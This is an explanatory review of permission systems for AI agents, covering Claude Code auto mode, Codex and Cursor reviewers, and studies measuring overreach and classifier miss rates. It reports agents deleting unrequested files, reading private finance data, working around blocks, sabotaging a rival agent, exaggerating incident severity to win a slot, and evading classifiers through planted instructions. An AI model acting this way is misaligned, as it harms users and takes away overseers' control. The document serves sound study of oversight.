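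Anthropic has changed which actions auto mode blocks. Its first account of auto mode listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block. The current defaults allow this in the repository the agent is working in, subject to checks on what the push contains. Between Soldani's checks of Anthropic's documentation in August and on November 12, the company added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203. A deployer's knowledge of the rules may therefore be out of date within months.

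Anthropic advises using auto mode when the user trusts the general direction of a task, and keeping human review for sensitive operations. So the user still has to decide which tasks are suitable for auto mode before the classifier sorts the individual actions within them.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their automated reviewers Auto-review. OpenAI described its version in spring 2026 and released an update around the end of July, so some details may have changed.

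| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the reviewer checks** | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox | Actions that allow rules or the sandbox don't already cover |
| **What it receives** | User messages, standing instructions, tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | The action, the user's request, and any project files it opens |
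| **When it steps aside** | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Some blocks lead to a question for the user |
| **Default** | Yes, for most interactive sessions | No, the user reviews | Yes, for new users |

Auto mode and Codex can treat the same action differently. Suppose an agent tries to delete an old project file that has no backup. Auto mode sends the deletion command to its classifier, which by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Codex can typically delete the file without review, because the command stays inside the sandbox. But Codex may handle "cancel my job" better. A request to the cluster has to leave the sandbox, and the Codex reviewer normally receives the list of jobs, so it might be able to tell whose job it is. However, the reviewer also receives any text that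 an attacker has hidden in the list.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contains 9,280 of them, and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. After a denial, the agent finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These figures depend heavily on how OpenAI sets up its sandbox, and the reviewer never examines the 9,280 actions inside it.

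Cursor's reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They told the reviewer to be more lenient when less was at stake. They also ran each test case repeatedly, because a single run would not reveal a reviewer that allows an action six times out of ten and blocks it the other four. They usually took such inconsistency to mean that their policy was too vague, and made it more precise.

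### Twenty-one designs and five products

Researchers have proposed many other ways to let users set an agent's permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) searched for such proposals from April to early June 2026 by following citations from influential papers and surveys. They found 30 candidates, dropped nine as out of scope, and classified the other 21, which were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source program.

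The permission systems reviewed differ in how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it detects violations. Some let users write ordinary sentences or choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never". Others have users label data as private or public, or write rules in a structured language. Five need no input from the user because an AI model predicts the policy from the request and its context. To detect violations, some systems rely on a second AI model's judgment, some ask the user, and others run fixed code.

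Three aims recur in this research. Twelve systems are designed to save the user effort, and eleven state their rules in a formal language or logic that software can process exactly. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, usually with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Five of the low-effort systems are also deterministic and two also have formal rules, but no proposal fully achieves all three aims.

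Michael and Roesner think these overlaps suggest that a system with all three is technically achievable. It may be, but correctly translating what a user wants into formal rules will be hard. Suppose a user writes "don't email clients about the delay" and an AI model turns this into a ban on emails containing the word "delay". Fixed code will enforce that rule perfectly but still let through an email saying the shipment is late.

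Permissions also need to change as work changes, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let users alter or withdraw them. Commercial products generally do better. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Where a product allowed it, they connected a test Gmail account or a folder, tried each setting, and then withdrew access. Claude Cowork kept its permission to delete files in old sessions, and they found no way to revoke it within the app.

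The products mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the testers had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is easy to delete, so there is a case for letting an agent create one without asking, but the testers had chosen to approve drafts first, and nothing on the screen showed that the setting meant something else.

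### Making fewer actions consequential

A deployer can change the agent's environment so that fewer actions do lasting harm, instead of sorting actions better. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because version control can restore what the programmer has saved in it. A staging copy, a duplicate of a live system for testing changes, gives similar protection. Microsoft recommends letting its agent act alone on staging incidents while a person reviews its actions in production.

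Backups make deletions less serious, within limits. If a shop restores last night's copy of its database, it loses today's orders. The deployer also has to keep the backups where the agent can't reach them, or one mistaken clean-up could delete them along with the data.

For actions that leave the organisation, a delay can serve some of the same purpose. If the shop in the earlier example holds its agent's refunds in a queue until five o'clock, the manager can stop the whole batch with one decision. This works only if the manager checks the queue before five, and customers wait longer for their money. Email drafts use the same idea without a deadline, since a draft the agent writes stays unsent until a person sends it.

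A delay gives people more time to stop an action, but it doesn't make the action easier to undo afterwards. Clients who have read a message still know what it said, just as the colleagues who opened the salary folder know what was in it, and reversing a bank transfer takes outside help. Messages, disclosures and payments therefore need a check before release, even in an organisation with excellent backups.

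### What developers tell models about asking

Permission systems apply only when an agent proposes an action. Whether the agent stops earlier to ask what the user meant depends on its training and instructions, which can discourage questions. Auto mode encourages Claude to work without stopping for clarification, although Claude still asks questions if the user's request explicitly relies on its doing so. This suits long unattended jobs, but it also makes an agent more likely to decide on its own, for example, which sales opportunities are stale.

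Developers are stricter about what should happen after a refusal. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, OpenAI instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers the more general problem of incomplete instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and argues that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Models should use that judgment within firm boundaries and under human oversight. This lets an agent fill harmless gaps, but the agent has to recognise which gaps are harmless.

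Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, gives an agent less discretion when it meets an obstacle. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. An agent following it would leave a report unpublished if it could finish the upload only by breaking a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

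## Experiments on agents: do they stay within what they were asked to do?

Researchers can test whether agents recognise the limits of a job by setting up a simulated workplace, leaving the forbidden actions technically possible, and watching what the agent does. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who came up with Emily's inbox, built one of the most detailed of these tests, AuthorizationBench. It measures how often an agent working for a well-meaning user does something the user didn't authorise.

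### An authorization contract

Each task in AuthorizationBench has an "authorization contract" made up of an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the agent isn't authorized to take. In the earlier example of the programming error, the instruction is to diagnose the error, the completion criterion is a report of the right fix, and the unauthorized action is posting a forum reply from the user's account. The agent doesn't see the list. Another AI model reads the record of each run and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it stayed within its authorization.

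The researchers started with 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which they found in news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a working simulation, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to make 242 more, for a total of 286 tasks. Every task contains something that might lead the agent to overstep, such as an old instruction that still seems to apply after circumstances have changed, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a forged approval or a planted file containing instructions for the agent.

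The researchers didn't use access controls to block the forbidden action, because they wanted to observe the agent's own behaviour. They also made sure the agent could finish each task legitimately. An AI model plays the user, a busy professional who replies only when the agent gets in touch. This simulated user approves proposals within the task and refuses the rest.

Four models attempted every task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before acting. At both settings, each model ran in three different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Running all 24 combinations on 286 tasks gave 6,864 runs.

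### Overreach in one run in five

The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Completing a task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its instructions. The agents completed 92% of the tasks, and they overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed. They also overreached in some of the runs they did not complete. In one of these, a user asked for help finding this quarter's target figure in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there, and then ran out of steps.

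An agent that behaves well once may not do so the next time. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. Agents finished without overreaching in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of agent-task pairings. The second figure is more relevant to a deployer who assigns the same task repeatedly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared overreach under different conditions:

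| Comparison | Overreach rates | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | Same tasks, models and harnesses |
| Forbidden action does direct harm, or does not | 17.9% and 20.8% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious injection | 23.5% and 17.6% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | The agent chose whether to ask |

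More reasoning made almost no difference overall, but it did affect some models. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help an agent notice a limit, but it might also help it think of more things to try. The experiment can't show which happened, and a deployer can't assume that a higher reasoning setting makes an agent safer.

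### Agents are not much more careful when harm is possible

The comparison of tasks with and without direct harm, such as lost money, destroyed files or leaked personal data, matters most for separating routine work from consequential work. The two tasks in each pair involve the same kind of job and pressure, but the forbidden action causes direct harm in only one. Overreach rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points between the two versions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12), so agents did not appear to become much more careful when the stakes rose. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful, with an overreach rate of 17.9% with direct harm and 24.4% without.

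So a deployer can't assume that an agent will exceed its instructions only in minor ways. The permission system has to identify the harmful actions itself.

A line based on consequences alone would miss overreach in tasks without direct harm, even if it identified every task with direct harm. Emily's deleted promotions would be an example of such overreach. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach in AuthorizationBench, but they also made up 35% of the tasks, so their share of overreach mostly reflects the mix of tasks and doesn't predict what a deployer would see.

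Models' behavior seems to depend more on consequences when they judge an action than when they carry out a task. In Pochampally's scenarios, models chose to proceed less often when the proposed action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not account for the whole effect.

### Ordinary pressure works better than an attack

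Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions. This held for all four models and all three harnesses. One likely reason is that developers have worked hard to train models to resist planted instructions. An agent that ignores an order hidden in a web page may still act on an outdated note from its own user, or believe a colleague who claims an extra step is fine.

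This result is worrying for routine office work, where agents often encounter inconvenient procedures and friendly suggestions. A deployer who tests an agent only against attackers could miss the situations where it is more likely to overstep.

### Does asking first help?

Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overreached less often, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. The agents decided when to ask, so this is only a correlation. An agent may ask because it has already noticed a limit, which it might have respected anyway. Some tasks may also both prompt more questions and be easier to complete without overreaching.

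The timing of the questions makes the result harder to interpret. In 313 runs, an agent both overreached and asked the user something, but in 214 of those it asked only after it had first overreached. By the researchers' figures, when agents asked before any overreach, they went on to overreach in only about 5% of runs. But this comparison overstates how much asking helps, because an agent that oversteps with its first action never had a chance to ask beforehand.

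To find out whether asking the user prevents overreach, researchers would need to require agents to ask in some runs and not in others. They would also need real users, because the simulated user knew exactly what was outside the task and had instructions to refuse it. A real person might be unavailable or agree without reading the question.

Agents also ask less often in practice than their judgments suggest. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In the first, the model judged a proposed action; in the second, it did the job with simulated tools and could ask the user questions at any point. Every model asked less often when doing the job. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the jobs. The two forms differed in several ways, and the second never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still,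 a deployer who asks a model whether it would check before taking a described action may get too reassuring an answer.

When the agents did ask, a simple approval often wasn't enough. Pochampally answered 227 of their questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." Only 120 were plain requests for permission, and the agent went ahead after 117 of them. The other questions offered alternatives, asked about timing or combined a request for permission with a request for information. A permission prompt with only "allow" and "deny" buttons would suit just over half of the 227 questions.

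### Does it help to state the limits?

A deployer can also tell the agent what it may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving coding agents harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file, which holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything in the folder.

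For each of 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote two prompts that were identical except that one included a section on what the user consented to. They ran both in Claude Code with three models. Depending on the model, the overreach rate was between 0% and 3.9% with the section and between 15.8% and 21.1% without it.

These scenarios were hand-picked, and the benefit was much smaller in a broader test. When the researchers also varied the style of the prompt, the files in the folder and other details, stating the limits reduced one model's overreach by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 points in the hand-picked scenarios.

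Pochampally also found that models can follow clear limits. Three models that had to decide whether to act or ask under a written policy scored between 97.3% and 100%. But the policy determined the right answer in every case, which a real instruction such as "clean up the stale opportunities" doesn't do. Stating the limits takes little effort and probably helps, but it works best for situations the deployer has foreseen.

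### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

The experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. They based every task on a case in which an agent had overstepped, and included some pressure in each to do it again. Most requests to sort an inbox or summarise a report don't have both features. They also left the agents with access that many deployers would restrict.

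Other features of the test could make the rate too low. It counts only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so it misses any that the researchers didn't anticipate. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short to show what happens as an agent accumulates permissions over weeks. The everyday rate could well be much lower than 19.2%, but AuthorizationBench's results aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

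A test with more tempting shortcuts produced much higher rates of overreach. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, ran 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered a laborious permitted method and an unauthorised shortcut. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email using a contact record, but it could also search private sales records and a manager's mailbox. The more capable models overreached in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by gathering data they had no permission to use.

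The researchers call this a stress test, and their method of choosing tasks helps explain the high rates. Before the main experiment, two models each tried every task four times, and a task passed the automatic check only if a model overreached in at least two of the eight runs. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate of overreach in the main experiment. A reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and judged the permitted method feasible in only 70% of them. Even so, for 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one model completed the task without overreaching, so most of the tasks didn't force agents to overreach.

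Llama 4 Maverick overreached least in that test, in 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. Its low rate of overreach means little on its own, as with a permission system that blocks everything.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overreach rate of 19.5% across 10,000 runs of harmless coding tasks. Its similarity to AuthorizationBench's figure is a coincidence. The software ran more of the kinds of scenario that had already produced the most overreach. It also counted unrequested additions or deletions of files as overreach, even if the user would have welcomed them.

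*SNARE* and *Overeager Coding Agents* come from largely the same team, yet they rank the same products differently. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, the earlier study, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. In *SNARE*, the figures were 19.6% and 42.8%. Differences in the studies' scenarios, settings and definitions of overreach were enough to reverse the ranking, so one such test is not a sound basis for choosing between products. The reversal also weakens the earlier study as evidence that asking first keeps agents within their limits.

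Agents face a different kind of pressure when they can't finish the job within its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks in which the target lies outside the area the agent may test, so an agent that respects the limit has to fail. Automatic checks confirmed violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, and a review of runs in which the agent submitted no answer found 331 more. In ordinary work, an agent could face the same choice if the file it needs to finish a report is in a folder it has no permission to open.

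### What agents do when access is blocked

These tests mostly leave agents able to take forbidden actions, but many deployers block such actions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 coding agents coped with such restrictions on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest settings, agents could reach only approved websites, couldn't change most of the file system, and had no administrator privileges. The agents weren't told about the restrictions, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary technical failure.

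Under the strictest settings, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under those restrictions. On the other 82, agents stopped early in 2.7% of runs, compared with 2.4% when they had full access. They were much more likely to run out of time or produce a wrong solution.

The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks. They attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code after the normal method had failed. These workarounds don't count as overreach, because the agent was using methods the system allowed and didn't know that anyone had blocked the others on purpose. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 19.2% figure. It does show that agents readily look for another way when something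 stops them, as the agent at Anthropic did when it tried to publish an internal report on a public site.

### Newer models may behave differently

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested two agents on a shared system, each responsible for preparing its own software release. The system let either agent cancel the other's jobs, although neither had been assigned to do so. In the most competitive version, an agent's reward depended on doing better than its rival, and it saw a list of options that included interfering with the rival's release and described the benefit of doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. When the list left out that option, none of the three models in this experiment interfered, even though the tool for doing so was still available. Results for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

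The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 runs, which is a large improvement, though only in one artificial situation. When these models explained why they had held back, they mostly mentioned harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their own assignment. They may therefore be less careful about overreach that seems to hurt nobody.

Respecting an assignment doesn't always prevent harm either. In Kanchi's second simulation, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a slot that went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay its rival by exaggerating the severity in its own incident's record, which it had full authority to edit. A check would have to compare the reported severity with the facts of the incident to catch this, because the agent had changed only its own record.

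## Experiments on approval: can people or classifiers spot the actions that matter?

Since agents sometimes exceed their instructions, deployers depend on a second check, usually an automated reviewer or a person who answers permission prompts. Researchers can test either by placing an unacceptable action among ordinary ones and recording whether it is approved.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

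Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

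Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little in this experiment.

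Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start.

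The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so a mistaken approval had no consequences for them. A programmer who sees a command that would delete the company's database has more reason to stop and read it. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier didn't have to judge whether a user had agreed to something risky, which is harder. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, and it sells the classifier, which did better. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but programmers at work would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

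Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval on.

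### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry and analysed the results of 113. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

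Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions run and sent the rest to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model review, with some prompts | User's own rules |
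|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Average number of prompts** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Average time spent on permissions** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, it differed significantly from the group that saw every prompt, but not from the model-review group. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, to even out the group sizes, but an analysis of only the earlier participants gave a similar result.

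The rules did little because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", which only postpones the decision until a prompt appears. They set another 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, 199 led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Participants had sensible reasons to avoid a firm rule. A user who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. In three of the four categories, required actions and overreach had the same kind of consequence, so no rule about the consequence could separate them. In the fourth, private information, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any required action. Even there, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they had no way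 of knowing what would come up that day.

It is harder to explain why this group approved 66.8% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Selection may explain part of the gap, because people who had ruled something out with "never" saw no prompt for it, leaving more permissive participants to answer. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

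In the model-review group, an accurate classifier still gave a poor result. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, sent ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The other three were false alarms, out of 11 required actions. Participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach the model had sent them. The poor result came from these approvals rather than from the model's sorting, though seven cases are too few to establish how good the model is.

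### Why the two catch rates are so far apart

The 59.6% in Yan's study and the 13.6% in Anthropic's measure different things. The command in Anthropic's study was clearly dangerous. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant might welcome it. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who saw every prompt approved. They may have thought it was a good idea, and by approving they authorised it. Excluding the airport call, that group blocked about 68% of overreach.

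The participants did respond to consequences, at least roughly. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same number as approved $12 of travel insurance. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted a participant in the rules group to approve something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may not have thought about it for long.

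Yan's prompts were also easier to judge. Evaluating "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" takes no technical knowledge, whereas the consequences of a typed command can depend on a single option. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, so answering prompts was their whole task, while Anthropic's testers were interrupted by prompts during other work.

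Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's study. One in every two or three actions was bad, so participants were often reminded that the assistant could go too far. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad action per session, sometimes after dozens of harmless commands, which is probably closer to real work. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed, because Anthropic's testers did much worse than Yan's participants even early in their sessions. Neither study varied the wording, the frequency of bad actions and the assigned role separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

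A deployer who wants useful human approval could reasonably copy the conditions of Yan's study, which used few prompts, described actions plainly with the amount or recipient included, and gave people time to answer. Even then, participants let through about four in ten of the unrequested actions.

### Approving plans and checking results

People can also supervise an agent before it starts or after it finishes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants try four ways of overseeing agents on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct a problematic action as much once it became visible.

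This fits the earlier point that a plan can't cover obstacles the agent meets later. Chen and colleagues also found that, besides a way to intervene, participants needed to recognise, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment called for their judgment.

Checking the finished work has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect, and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem or because they misread the evidence of it.

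In earlier interviews by the same team, one regular AI user recalled finding that an article cited by a chatbot did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Many consequential mistakes by agents are harder to notice, because the software reports success even when an agent closes the wrong sales deal or emails the wrong client. The study was about reviewing code rather than approving actions, but a deployer who plans to catch mistakes afterwards would face the same difficulty.

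### Auto mode's measured error rates

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they make mistakes of their own. In March 2026, Anthropic published the first error rates for auto mode's classifier, which takes a quick look at each action and a slower one at anything it flags:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
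| **Misses among 52 real overeager actions** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut false alarms by about 95%, but it more than doubled the misses. Anthropic could have chosen the safer setting and blocked about one in twelve harmless actions, but users would probably have found that intolerable and switched the checks off.

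The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary delegation, because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to catch.

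In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the action would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it counted approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

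So the classifier was better at recognising consequential actions than at working out what the user had authorised. Authorisation matters because users often want dangerous things done. If a deployer stopped every dangerous action regardless of consent, the agent couldn't delete a branch even when a programmer had just told it to.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex produced broadly similar figures. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to help, and missed 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI staff. Users had already approved every request in that sample, so the remaining 0.9% is hard to interpret. If a tired user had approved something dangerous, the reviewer's refusal would count as an error. The synthetic cases may also be easier or harder than real ones, so the 9.7% doesn't show that OpenAI's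 reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

### Retests against attackers

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find attacks that the classifier missed. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding the repository checks described earlier.

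Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the unseen and shared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic had access to the shared ones when it designed the changes. Anthropic did not publish a matching false-alarm rate, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions in general. Anthropic also warned against treating 7% as the miss rate in everyday use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

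Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whole products for Anthropic against instructions planted in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when the latest Claude models ran without the permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the checks. The automated reviewer in Codex made a clearer difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the version tested.

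### Ambiguous requests

How well a classifier resists attackers is a poor guide to how it will handle an honest but vague request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests in April 2026, without Anthropic's involvement. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four tasks in running software: deleting old branches of a project, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files.

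In one request, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also holds jobs with almost identical names that the user has not authorised the agent to change. For each request, the researchers used a fixed rule based on ticket, owner and environment to list the items the agent could change. An AI model then compared the agent's actions with that list. The model's judgements matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

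The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the unauthorised ones, partly because more than a third of all the actions were of a type it exempts from review. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

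The classifier blocked 29.7% of unauthorised actions and 31.9% of authorised ones, so in this test a block was almost no help in judging whether an action was authorised. A stricter or more lenient setting would not have fixed that. The 31.9% figure is somewhat inflated because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command, and each attempt counted again.

The classifier flagged more actions when the stakes were higher. For requests concerning live systems or other shared resources, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier didn't get much better at telling whose job was whose, as one would expect given that it never receives the list of jobs. In the job-cancelling tasks, which closely resemble the "cancel my job" incident at Anthropic, auto mode stopped 15 unauthorised actions and allowed 17.

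Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, used artificial systems, and tested one agent model with the version of auto mode available that month. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, which may help with part of the problem. But office work often involves similar names and shared folders, and users seldom specify which items they mean when they think it's obvious. Deployers should expect far more than 17% of mistakes to get through when requests are ambiguous in this way.

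There may also be harmful actions that a permission system would allow but that the agent never happens to propose. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for these by testing five permission systems, including auto mode, on actions that a task did and did not need. In one of the 97 tasks, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a standing rent payment, which should become 1,200. The researchers also proposed wrong amounts, such as 0 and 0.01. Auto mode allowed the correct payment and refused both of these. Of the other systems, Progent allowed all three amounts and CaMeL refused all three.

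Across all tasks, the five systems differed widely in how much unneeded access they left open. Two left almost the same amount open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under one than under the other. Another system was strict partly because it refused actions the tasks entitled the agent to take. Some of the unneeded actions were harmless, such as checking a bank balance, though the scoring gives more weight to actions that are irreversible or affect other people.

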